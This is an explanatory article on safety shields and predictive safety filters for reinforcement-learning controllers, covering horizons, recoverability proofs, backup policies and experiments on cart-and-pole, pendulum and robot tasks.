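# Safety shields in reinforcement learning: guarantees over long horizons and the cost in reward

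## What is a safety shield, and what does "horizon" mean here?

A safety shield is a program that sits between a machine and a controller that has learned its task by reinforcement learning. At every step, the shield checks the action the controller proposes, lets it through if it is safe, and substitutes another if it could lead to an accident. Control engineers call it a safety filter. Researchers have tried shields mostly in simulation, on robots, vehicles and classic control exercises such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

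Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. For example, a car may have to reach a goal without hitting anything. Its *state* at each time step consists of its position, heading and speed, and the positions of the obstacles around it. The controller outputs an *action*, which is a combination of steering, throttle and brake. The car moves, and the controller receives the new state and a numerical *reward*, such as how much closer the car has come to the goal. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and is usually a neural network in current systems. The *learned policy* is the one training produces.

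Training aims at a high *return*, the reward added up over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Often later rewards count for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

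This objective does not rule out crashes. A designer can subtract points for collisions, which usually makes the policy crash less, but it may still risk a crash if cutting a corner saves enough time. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the remedies into three families: reshaping the reward in this way, adding a separate cost with a limit on it, and blocking unsafe actions. Shields belong to the last family, and "safe" has a different meaning for them than for cost limits.

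### A limit on cost, or a rule without exceptions

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the return subject to a limit on expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular formulations in the field and write the constraint as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_c^t \, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi$$

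where $c$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs, and $\xi$ is the limit. Suppose every step in contact with an obstacle costs 1, there is no discounting, and the limit is 0.1. A car that scrapes a wall for a single step in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint. So does a car that crashes in one episode out of a hundred and stays in contact for ten steps. Discounting loosens things further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a car could touch an obstacle at step 500 of every single episode and remain far below the limit, because a contact that late adds less than 0.01 to the total.

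One can also limit the probability of any violation during the episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable cost constraint implies such a limit, but that the two are not equivalent. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so capping the undiscounted expected count at 0.1 also caps the chance at 10%. But a 10% cap on the chance does not guarantee an expected count of at most 0.1, because a rare crash may last many steps. Both constraints allow some violations unless the limit is zero, and the usual algorithms do not reliably keep to the limit during learning.

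The stricter rule is that the system never enters an unsafe state. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call methods that enforce this rule "provably safe" and methods that only bound violations "statistically safe". Shields, at least in their original form, enforce the strict rule, but probabilistic shields block an action only when its risk exceeds a threshold. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, argue that the appropriate rule depends on the stakes. A robot vacuum cleaner may occasionally bump into furniture, whereas even a tiny probability of failure is a problem in driving. They answer the common objection that absolute safety is impossible by explaining that a guarantee rules out a particular class of failure only under stated conditions.

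Under the strict rule, a shield must refuse actions that make a later collision unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall that spans the road, it can no longer avoid a crash.

### The loop of proposal, check and replacement

At each step, the learned policy proposes an action, say full throttle. The shield predicts where that action would take the car. If the car could still avoid every collision from there, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the shield sends a different command, perhaps braking, and the step counts as an *intervention*. The car moves, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the loop repeats.

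*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on monitoring reactive systems. It also describes an alternative in which the shield acts first and gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The goal in both arrangements is minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. A shield that blocks safe actions is *conservative*.

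When a shield replaces an action during training, the learner needs a rule for how to reward the action it proposed. If the policy proposed throttle and the shield braked instead, Alshiekh and colleagues allow the learner either to punish throttle or to credit it with the reward that braking brought. Neither method guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training and be fast enough to keep up for as long as the machine runs. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shielded training in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of the experiments, the final policies from shielded training behaved less safely than policies trained without a shield.

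### From precomputed shields to checks on the fly

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the entire shield before training began. They needed a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and a coarse finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. They combined the two into a game that the environment wins if the specification is ever violated and the controller wins otherwise. An algorithm solves the game by starting with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adding every state from which, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set, until no new state qualifies. The controller can stay safe forever from every state outside the final set, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep it outside.

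Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, which would fill the tank from a level of 94. The backward computation produced this limit, which was not in the specification, and a matching rule that opens the valve when the level gets too low.

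Shields are hard to compute in advance when there are many states. If the car is described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed, each divided into 100 values, there are 100 million states, which is manageable. Adding one other car with four variables of its own raises the number to $10^{16}$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current precomputed shields can handle up to billions of states. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Coarser models help, but they make the safety computation imprecise and can leave the shield conservative. Reachability analysis, the counterpart in control engineering for continuous systems, also scales poorly. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) judge it too computationally demanding for real-time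 use on high-dimensional nonlinear systems.

Precomputed shields remain in use where a small model captures everything that matters for safety. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library that calculates the risk of every action in every state of such a model once, before training, and then looks up the results. They demonstrate it in grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Precomputing a shield for a car in open traffic is harder because the obstacles differ on every road. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, points out that a precomputed shield must treat the surroundings as part of the state to handle new ones, which increases the number of dimensions.

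The solution is to check each state only when the car reaches it. This takes some computation at every step, but the designer doesn't have to analyse the vast majority of states, which the car will never visit.

Model predictive control, long used in chemical plants and oil refineries, provides the pattern for this. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to search for the sequence of actions that gives the best result over a fixed number of future steps without breaking any constraint. It carries out only the first action, measures the new state and searches again, so the plan always covers the same number of future steps. A shield can use this kind of search to test a proposed action, allowing the action if a safe plan exists from the resulting state. According to Bastani, earlier work of this type focused on linear systems, where the search is tractable. Bastani's own method,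 model predictive shielding, keeps the forward simulation but replaces the search with a fixed *backup policy*, a controller whose only purpose is to bring the system to a safe condition and keep it there.

### Four lengths that share one name

Any method that looks ahead has to stop somewhere, and researchers call that point a horizon. They use the word for at least four different lengths, and sometimes use the same letter for more than one of them.

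| Symbol | Name | What it counts | Letter in other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | episode length | steps for which the task runs | $H$ in Wachi and colleagues |
| $N$ | recovery horizon | steps the backup policy has, in simulation, to reach safety | $T_B$ in Kim and colleagues |
| $H$ | avoidance horizon | steps over which the shield requires that no violation occur | $k$ in Könighofer and colleagues, $h$ in Pranger and Könighofer |
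| $n$ | planning horizon | steps over which a planner searches for a rewarding recovery | $n$ in Banerjee and colleagues |

Let the car make ten decisions a second. A ten-minute drive then has an episode length $T$ of 6,000 steps.

The recovery horizon $N$ is far shorter. Suppose the backup policy brakes to a standstill, and a parked car on an empty test track is safe while it stays parked. The parked states form an *invariant set*, meaning a set of safe states that a given controller never leaves once inside. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy can safely reach the invariant set from it within $N$ steps. Braking from 20 metres per second takes four seconds, or 40 steps. With $N$ set to 30, the shield would reject that speed even on a clear road, which is conservative but not dangerous.

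If the avoidance horizon $H$ is too short, the shield is instead too permissive. A shield of this type has no backup policy and requires only that no violation occur within the next $H$ steps. With $H = 10$, the check covers one second, or 20 metres of road, which is half the distance the car needs to stop. In an example from Pranger and Könighofer, the shield blocks any action after which the risk of an unsafe state within 15 steps exceeds 5%, even if the controller acts as safely as it can from then on. The calculation excludes anything after step 15. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore reach a state where every available action is risky.

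The planning horizon $n$ affects reward. The backup policy would stop the car in front of an obstacle, but Banerjee and colleagues' planner searches $n$ steps ahead for a way around it. Each state along the planned route must still pass the separate $N$-step recovery check.

Episode length can mean two things, because a controller may run for longer in use than it did in training. Bastani trained a controller for the cart and pole on episodes of 200 steps and then ran it for 1,000, with a recovery horizon of 100. "The horizon" in that experiment could mean any of these three numbers. The terms Mestres and colleagues use are also easy to misread. Their $N$ is the number of sample runs behind each estimate, and the "safety horizon" in their main safety result counts updates to the policy during training.

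Confusing these lengths leads to wrong conclusions about guarantees. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), where the controller has to learn the dynamics, the choice of $N$ has no effect on the safety proof, but $T$ matters a great deal. The method can divide a total risk allowance evenly among the steps of an episode, so an allowance of 5% leaves 0.005% per step over 1,000 steps and 0.001% per step over 5,000.

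Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot's mission usually lasts longer than the robot can predict, so they require safety at all future times. The first question about any shield that looks ahead is therefore whether a check covering 40 steps can protect a drive of 6,000 steps, or a run several times longer than any in training. The second is how much reward the shield gives up. A robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would return it. A useful shield has to let the learned policy earn most of the reward it would have earned alone. How much the policy earns depends on how often the shield intervenes and which actions it substitutes.

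## How can a short look ahead keep a system safe indefinitely?

A simulation of a few seconds can protect a run of any length if it must end in a state the system can hold indefinitely, such as a car standing still. Without that requirement, checking the same few seconds for collisions gives no lasting protection.

### The braking car

The car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From speed $v$ with deceleration $b$, stopping takes a distance of

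$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ metres}$$

and two seconds. If the wall is 6 metres away, a crash is certain. Even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall at 6.3 metres per second.

Suppose a shield requires only that the car can avoid a collision for the next 0.5 seconds. Under full braking, the car covers 4.4 metres in that time, so the shield accepts any greater distance from the wall. But the car needs 10 metres to stop, so between 4.4 and 10 metres the shield accepts positions from which a crash is unavoidable. A car that holds its speed spends more than half a second in this range before the check fails. If it then brakes fully, it still hits the wall at 7.5 metres per second.

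Now suppose the shield requires a plan that ends with the car at rest in front of the wall. No such plan exists at 6 metres, or at any distance below 10, so the shield rejects all of these positions and has to intervene earlier, while the car can still stop in time.

A longer collision check would help, but only up to a certain speed. Two seconds are enough at 10 metres per second, because the car can brake to a stop in that time. At higher speeds, the same check again accepts positions from which a crash is certain. If the check instead requires that the car can stop within the look ahead, making the look ahead too short only makes the shield more conservative. With a look ahead of half a second, the shield never lets the car exceed 2.5 metres per second, which is very slow, but the car never hits the wall, however long it drives. The guarantee therefore comes from the requirement to stop,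 and the length of the look ahead determines how much freedom the car has.

Hsu and colleagues reserve the term "safe set" for states from which a controller can avoid failure for ever.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's model predictive shielding demands a safe ending and uses one fixed way of getting there. The designer supplies a model $f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, a backup policy $\pi_b$ and its invariant set $S_{\text{inv}}$. At each step, the shield does the following:

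1. It predicts the state $s'$ that the learned policy's action would produce.
2. It simulates the backup policy from $s'$ and tests each state along the way. If the simulation reaches the invariant set, $s'$ is recoverable. If it reaches an unsafe state first, or uses up its $N$ steps, $s'$ is not recoverable.
3. If $s'$ is recoverable, the shield carries out the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup policy's action for the current state.

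Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second, with full braking as its backup policy and $N = 30$. It is 11.5 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the learned policy proposes to hold that speed. One step later the car would be 10.5 metres away. In simulation, braking from there stops it half a metre short of the wall, so the shield accepts the action. At the next step the learned policy again proposes to hold speed, which would put the car 9.5 metres away. In simulation, braking from there hits the wall, so the shield brakes instead.

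The car still has half a metre to spare at this point. As long as the learned policy proposes holding the current speed, the shield keeps braking, because one more step at that speed would cover more than that half metre. Below 5 metres per second, a step covers less than half a metre, so the shield accepts the proposal again and the car doesn't have to stop after an intervention. Bastani makes the same point about a running robot, which can resume running as soon as the learned policy's action passes the check.

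For each decision, the shield predicts $s'$ and simulates at most $N$ steps. If the processor is too slow, the designer can set a time limit. Bastani notes that the shield may then treat an unfinished simulation as a failure and use the backup policy, which is safe in any case.

### Why the system stays recoverable

Bastani's proof is an induction over time steps. Write $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ for the states that the backup policy would pass through from $s_0$. Then $s_0$ is recoverable if, for some $t < N$,

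$$s_t \in S_{\text{inv}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \in S_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for all } i \le t$$

where $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of states that break no safety rule. The claim is that if the system is in a recoverable state now, it will be in one at the next step.

If the shield accepts the learned policy's action, the next state has passed the check, so it is recoverable. If the shield rejects the action, it applies the backup policy. The current state is recoverable, meaning the backup policy has a safe route from it to the invariant set. After one step, the rest of that route is still safe and is one step shorter. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup policy keeps it there. The next state is therefore recoverable in every case, and since all recoverable states are safe, the system never enters an unsafe one.

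This argument doesn't depend on the episode length $T$. The value of $N$ affects which states count as recoverable, but the induction works for any value. A check covering three seconds only has to protect the car until the next check, a tenth of a second later. If the next check fails, the shield still has the route it verified before.

The learned policy doesn't appear in the proof either, so it can be badly trained, or change in the middle of a run, without affecting the guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* describes this kind of proof as "policy-agnostic". This independence from the policy is why a shield can protect a system while the policy is still learning by trial and error.

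The proof does make some assumptions about everything else:

- The model is exact and deterministic, so the real system moves to precisely the state that the shield simulated. Bastani also assumes that the sensors locate obstacles accurately.
- The system starts in a recoverable state. Bastani asks for a start inside the invariant set, which is more than the induction needs. No shield can save a car that is already too close to the wall to stop.
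- The invariant set is valid, meaning that all its states are safe and the backup policy never leaves it. A car parked on a level crossing would not meet this condition.

Hsu and colleagues warn that a model in discrete steps does not by itself show whether the system is safe between them. At 10 metres per second and ten checks a second, the car moves a metre from one simulated position to the next, and it could hit a narrow post in between. Designers need a safety margin around obstacles, or a finer simulation, to rule out such a collision.

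The assumption of an exact model is the hardest of the three to meet outside a simulator. The designer chooses the invariant set, and most of the work in building this type of shield goes into that set and the backup policy.

### Building the backup policy

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. One part holds the system at a safe equilibrium, which is a safe state $s$ with an action $a$ that keeps the system there, so $f(s, a) = s$. Examples are a walking robot standing upright, a hovering quadcopter, and a motionless cart and pole with the pole pointing exactly upwards. This part of the policy outputs $a$ when the system is in $s$.

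Without a recovery policy, the shield would allow only actions that lead directly from one equilibrium to another. A robot standing still could not take a step, since the first instant of the step would take it out of equilibrium. The recovery policy steers the system back to a safe equilibrium, so the learned policy can enter any state from which that recovery succeeds within $N$ steps.

For a car, the recovery policy can be as simple as braking hard. For a running robot, there is no obvious rule for stopping without falling over, so Bastani suggests training the recovery policy by reinforcement learning too. To start this training from states that the learned policy visits, the learned policy first runs for a random number of steps, up to $N$. If the system is still safe, the recovery policy then takes over and earns reward for reaching an equilibrium.

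The recovery policy can be another neural network because the shield relies only on recoveries that it has just simulated. If the simulation shows that the recovery policy would fail from some state, the shield keeps the system out of that state. A poor recovery policy therefore makes the shield more conservative but no less safe, as long as the model is right. Hsu and colleagues add that a small invariant set has a similar effect, because the recovery policy has more trouble reaching it. With the largest possible safe set and the best possible safety policy, the shield would block only actions that make failure unavoidable.

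The equilibrium part has no such protection, because the shield stops simulating once the simulation reaches the invariant set and assumes that the system can stay there forever. This assumption covers infinitely many future steps, so the designer has to prove it in advance.

### Certifying a region around an unstable equilibrium

The proof is trivial for a parked car but harder for an upright pole, because the pole's equilibrium is unstable. The slightest disturbance tips the pole, and the fixed action that held it in place does not bring it back. A recovery policy would also have to bring the cart and pole to one exact combination of angle and speed, which it would almost never do. The designer therefore needs a controller that corrects small deviations and a region around the equilibrium in which that controller provably works.

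Bastani uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. Close to the equilibrium, the motion is nearly linear. If $s$ and $a$ now stand for deviations from the equilibrium state and action, the next deviation is roughly $As + Ba$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The regulator minimises the total of

$$s^\top Q s + a^\top M a$$

over all future steps. The first term penalises distance from the equilibrium and the second penalises effort, with weights $Q$ and $M$ that the designer chooses. For linear motion, the best policy has the simple form $a = Ks$. On the cart and pole, this means accelerating the cart by a weighted sum of its position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The same calculation gives the total future cost from any state, $V(s) = s^\top P s$.

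The real system is not linear, so the regulator may fail far from the equilibrium. The function $V$ helps the designer find the region where the regulator works. $V$ is like the height of a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom. If the regulator never moves the system uphill from any state at or below height $\epsilon$, the system stays within the states with $V(s) \le \epsilon$, so they form an invariant set. The designer wants the largest $\epsilon$ for which this holds and all these states are safe.

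Testing sample states cannot settle the question, because the condition must hold at every one of infinitely many points. Sum-of-squares optimisation can settle it when the dynamics are polynomial. The idea is that a polynomial which equals a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. For example,

$$2x^2 - 2xy + y^2 = x^2 + (x - y)^2$$

is at least zero for all $x$ and $y$. A computer can search for such decompositions efficiently. The condition only needs to hold inside the region, so Bastani adds a term with a multiplier $\lambda(s) \ge 0$:

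$$V(s) - V(f(s, Ks)) + \lambda(s)\,(V(s) - \epsilon) \ge 0$$

Inside the region, $V(s) - \epsilon$ is negative or zero, so the inequality can hold only if $V$ does not increase from one step to the next. Outside it, the extra term can be as large as necessary, so the inequality does not restrict the regulator. A similar inequality for each safety limit ensures that the region contains no unsafe states.

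Any region found this way is invariant, but it may be smaller than necessary because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The cart and pole test system poses a more serious problem because its equations contain sines and cosines. Bastani replaced these with polynomial approximations of degree five and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee does not hold in that case. The approximation is very accurate near the upright position, and the system stayed safe in the experiments.

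In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a pendulum with a mass of 2 kilograms, a length of 1 metre and a motor that can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque. The safety rule allows it to lean up to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, from upright. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, the pull on the pendulum exceeds the motor's maximum torque beyond 0.15 radians, so a pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is within the safety limit but certain to fall. The region they certify for a linear-quadratic regulator is smaller still, and includes a pendulum at rest only up to about 0.07 radians. Keeping the pendulum inside this region would be very conservative, and a shield can allow much more by requiring only that the pendulum be able to return to it.

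Later methods still depend on this preparation. For example, the 2026 method with learned dynamics assumes that the designer already has a linear backup policy and a matching invariant set.

### The predictive safety filter

Bastani's shield tests a single way back to safety. If braking would not stop the car in time, the shield rejects the action, even if the car could have steered around the obstacle. The predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed for nonlinear systems, searches for a way back instead. In its basic version, with a perfectly known model, it solves this problem at every step:

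$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}} \ \lVert a_0 - \hat{a} \rVert$$

subject to

$$s_0 = s, \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad s_i \in S_{\text{safe}}, \quad a_i \in A, \quad s_N \in S_{\text{term}}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the learned policy's proposed action, $s$ is the current state, and $A$ is the set of actions that the motors or brakes can deliver. The constraints describe a plan of $N$ actions that starts from the current state, obeys the model, stays safe throughout and ends in the terminal safe set, $S_{\text{term}}$. From any state in that set, a simple controller is known to keep the system safe from then on.

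The objective depends only on the plan's first action. If some safe plan begins with $\hat{a}$, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the learned policy's action unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the closest action that begins a safe plan. As usual in model predictive control, it carries out only the first action, then plans again. The remaining $N - 1$ actions prove that the system can reach safety, but it may never carry them out.

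*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes model predictive shielding as a variant of this filter that replaces the optimisation with a simulation. Whenever Bastani's backup policy can reach the terminal set in time, its actions form a valid plan for the filter. With the same terminal set and number of steps, the filter therefore accepts at least as many states as shielding does, and often more.

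The terminal set can be small, because planning extends the range of safe states far beyond it. In Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum example, the filter planned 20 steps ahead, or one second, and accepted a range of states about as large as the largest safe set they could compute by reachability analysis.

This requires extra computation. According to Schoellig and colleagues, if the dynamics are linear and the constraints are flat-sided, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. With nonlinear dynamics it becomes non-convex, so a solver can get stuck on a poor plan or fail to find one that exists.

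### Recursive feasibility

The filter is useful only if, whenever a plan exists at one step, another exists at the next. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

The proof takes the old plan and shifts it. Suppose the filter has found the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ and carries out $a_0$. At the next step, the actions $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ still lead safely to the terminal set, but they make a plan of only $N - 1$ steps. The missing action comes from the terminal controller. If the terminal set is invariant, the controller has an action $a_{\text{term}}$ that keeps the system inside it, and

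$$a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{N-1}, a_{\text{term}}$$

is a complete plan that meets every constraint. The solver may find a plan that stays closer to the learned policy's new proposal, but it can always fall back on this one.

Without the end condition, the argument fails at the last action. The old plan would still cover $N - 1$ steps, but nothing would ensure that a safe action exists for the step after that. This is why the car with the half-second collision check can find a plan at every step and then suddenly have none.

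The shifted plan satisfies the constraints whatever the objective is. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) points out that recursive feasibility therefore does not depend on the action that the learned policy outputs. Bastani's proof does not depend on that action either, for much the same reason.

### When the problem has no solution

Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 version allows a more general terminal set, which the system may leave as long as it remains safe. They test the method on a pendulum that starts hanging down and has to swing up. Its terminal set contains angles within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, at up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum that reaches 30 degrees while still moving outwards will swing a little further before it falls back. This is safe, since the limit on that side is at least 60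 degrees, but the pendulum leaves the terminal set. The shifted plan may then end outside the terminal set, and the $N$-step problem can have no solution.

The filter deals with this by shortening the plan. If it found a 20-step plan at the previous step and finds none now, it looks for a 19-step plan. One must exist, because the rest of the old plan qualifies. If there is still no 20-step plan at the next step, the filter looks for an 18-step plan, and so on. After 20 failures in a row, the system has reached the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. As soon as a full-length plan exists again, the filter returns to normal operation. Hsu and colleagues mention the same fallback for when the solver fails to find a plan, so a non-convex problem need not leave the system without a safe action.

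All this assumes that the system is where the old plan said it would be. A gust of wind can push a drone into a state from which no safe plan of any length exists, and then the old plan doesn't help either. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) observe in *Predictive control barrier functions* that the filter then produces no sensible action, just when the system most needs one.

A common remedy is to soften the constraints. The filter first calculates the smallest violations that make a plan possible. It then considers only plans that stay within those violations and chooses the action closest to the proposed one. If a plan without violations exists, the result is the same as with the original constraints. Softening ensures that the filter always has an action to carry out, but it does not by itself ensure that the system will return to a state with a safe plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) therefore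 make the constraints slightly stricter for each later step of the plan and add a special condition on its last state. They prove that with these changes the total violation shrinks from one step to the next until the original problem has a solution again. When violations were needed, the filter guarantees only that the system recovers, since it may already have broken a safety rule.

### Switching or the smallest correction

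Both kinds of shield keep the system safe under the same assumptions, but Bastani's shield switches to the backup policy for a step, while the predictive safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible.

Making the smallest correction at each step does not necessarily give the smallest correction over the whole manoeuvre. In the example above, the shield first stepped in when the car was 10.5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. Bastani's shield brakes at the full 5 metres per second squared. The filter calculates that about half of that is enough to keep a stop possible and brakes at 2.5, so the passengers notice the first correction less. But this uses up the car's spare half metre, and if the learned policy keeps proposing to hold the car's speed, the filter has to brake with full force from the next step on.

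Switching can also make a system jitter, because control passes back and forth between the two policies if the learned policy keeps pushing towards the limit. Wabersich and colleagues tested several filters on their pendulum with an input of full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. All of them kept the pendulum safe. A simple switching filter, which used the linear-quadratic regulator as its backup, produced rapid jumps in torque. The predictive filter with 20 steps gave smooth commands and stayed closest to the input torque overall, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation. With only two steps, it deviated from the input more than any other filter.

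The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because the simple filter also had to stay inside the small certified region. Another switching filter, with a much larger safe set from reachability analysis, jittered considerably less. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the size of the safe set.

Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter would do if it were given all future requests in advance. It overrode the requested torque for less than two seconds at the start, which put the pendulum in a position from which it could follow every later request safely. The ideal filter did far better than all the practical ones, and the differences among the practical ones were small by comparison. Intervening only at the last moment gives worse results than intervening early, even when each intervention is as small as possible.

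A shield usually can't predict what a human driver will ask for next, but it can simulate a learned policy. Gatekeeper, a method that Kim and colleagues compare with model predictive shielding, uses such simulations. Bastani's check simulates the backup policy taking over after a single step. Gatekeeper also checks later takeover times by simulating the learned policy for several seconds before the backup policy. It lets the learned policy continue if any of these simulated trajectories stays safe until it reaches the invariant set. Gatekeeper has the same end condition and guarantee as Bastani's shield, but it accepts some actions in addition to all those that Bastani's shield accepts.

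Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. Under model predictive shielding, the robot's own controller ran on 55% of steps. Backup CBF, which looks for the closest safe action instead of switching controllers, intervened more often, so the robot's controller ran on only 29%. With both methods, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket once, set off when the obstacle had passed and arrived safely, and its own controller ran on 87.5% of steps.

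## What happens when an episode runs longer than in training?

A learned policy can be perfectly safe for the length of its training episodes and still fail in a longer run. Bastani showed this on the cart and pole in an early experiment from 2019, published in 2021, in which the shielded controller stayed safe throughout. Whether a shielded controller also earns more reward over a long run depends mainly on whether an accident ends the run.

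### Five times the training length

The controller in this experiment sets the cart's acceleration. Its task is to move the cart to the right at a speed of 0.1 while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) of upright. Bastani trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units to do this. Each training episode lasted 200 steps and started with the cart almost still near the origin and the pole nearly upright. The recovery policy was a second network of the same size, also trained on 200-step episodes.

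Bastani compared three controllers: the learned policy alone, the same policy behind a shield with a recovery horizon $N$ of 100, and a controller with a shield where $N = 0$, which means no recovery policy.

The reward was the distance the cart travelled, and all results are averages over 100 runs from random starting states. In runs of 200 steps, all three controllers were 100% safe, so the shield reduced the reward without preventing any accidents. The cart travelled furthest under the learned policy without a shield, and less far with the full shield. It travelled very little with $N = 0$, because the system could not leave the certified region around a motionless cart and an upright pole.

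Bastani then ran the networks for 1,000 steps without retraining them. Both shielded versions remained 100% safe. The learned policy alone still earned a good reward, but its safety probability fell to almost zero. Bastani defines this probability as the chance that a randomly chosen state from a run is safe. By that definition, a policy that is safe for its first 200 steps would score at least 20% over 1,000, so the near-zero figure is probably the share of runs without any violation.

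The reward depends only on distance, so the policy could earn a good reward while breaking the safety rule. A cart earns the same reward for moving right whether its pole leans by 5 degrees or 50.

The version with $N = 0$ was as safe as the full shield, so the recovery policy did not make the cart safer in this test. It gave the cart room to move, which is why Bastani calls it critical for good performance.

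This is a single experiment on a system with only four state variables. The shield had the exact equations of motion, and nothing random happened after the start of a run. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) found, in tests that included the cart and pole, that small random disturbances are enough to break the guarantee.

### Why a learned policy can fail late

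Bastani's explanation is that a learned policy is tailored to the states that came up in training, and a longer run leads to other states. On the cart and pole, the difference is most likely in the cart's position. At a constant velocity, the cart is five times as far from its starting point after 1,000 steps as after 200. The pole balances the same way everywhere on the track, but the network takes the position as one of its four inputs and was not trained on such large values, so its output there may not be sensible.

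The part of the backup policy that holds the pole upright doesn't have this problem. It measures position from wherever the cart currently is, so its certified region moves with the cart and is as valid at step 1,000 as at step 1. The safety proof is also the same for any episode length $T$.

However, the recovery policy is a neural network trained on the same short episodes, and it too may work badly far from the start. If it does, the shield rejects any action that relies on it, and the cart stays safe but barely moves, as it does with $N = 0$. A long run can therefore reduce a shielded controller's reward even when the run poses no danger.

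Late failures can also come from the training objective. If training adds up rewards over 200 steps, nothing that happens after step 200 affects the total. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. In the first state, the player can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best strategy is to stay in the first state and jump at the last step. If a policy has learned to jump at step 200 and the run continues to step 1,000, it gains 1 and then loses 800.

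The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it on 300-step episodes and included the remaining time among its inputs. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which added some distance. It would have fallen over if the episode had continued.

Their remedy for tasks without a natural end is a small change to the training algorithm. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state as the next reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

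$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s')$$

When an episode ends, the algorithm drops the second term, the estimate of future reward, because no more reward will come. This is correct if the robot has fallen, but wrong if the episode has only reached its time limit. Pardo and colleagues keep the second term when the time limit ends an episode, so the policy still learns to finish in a good state. With this change, a robot trained on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and test runs lasted 1,000, and the corrected algorithm reached far more targets than the standard one.

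Late failure is therefore not inevitable, even without a shield. Bastani's training also summed rewards over 200 steps, so unfamiliar positions and a short-horizon objective may both have contributed to the failure on the cart and pole. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Better training may remove both problems, but even a million successful test steps don't show what the robot would do from a state the test never reached.

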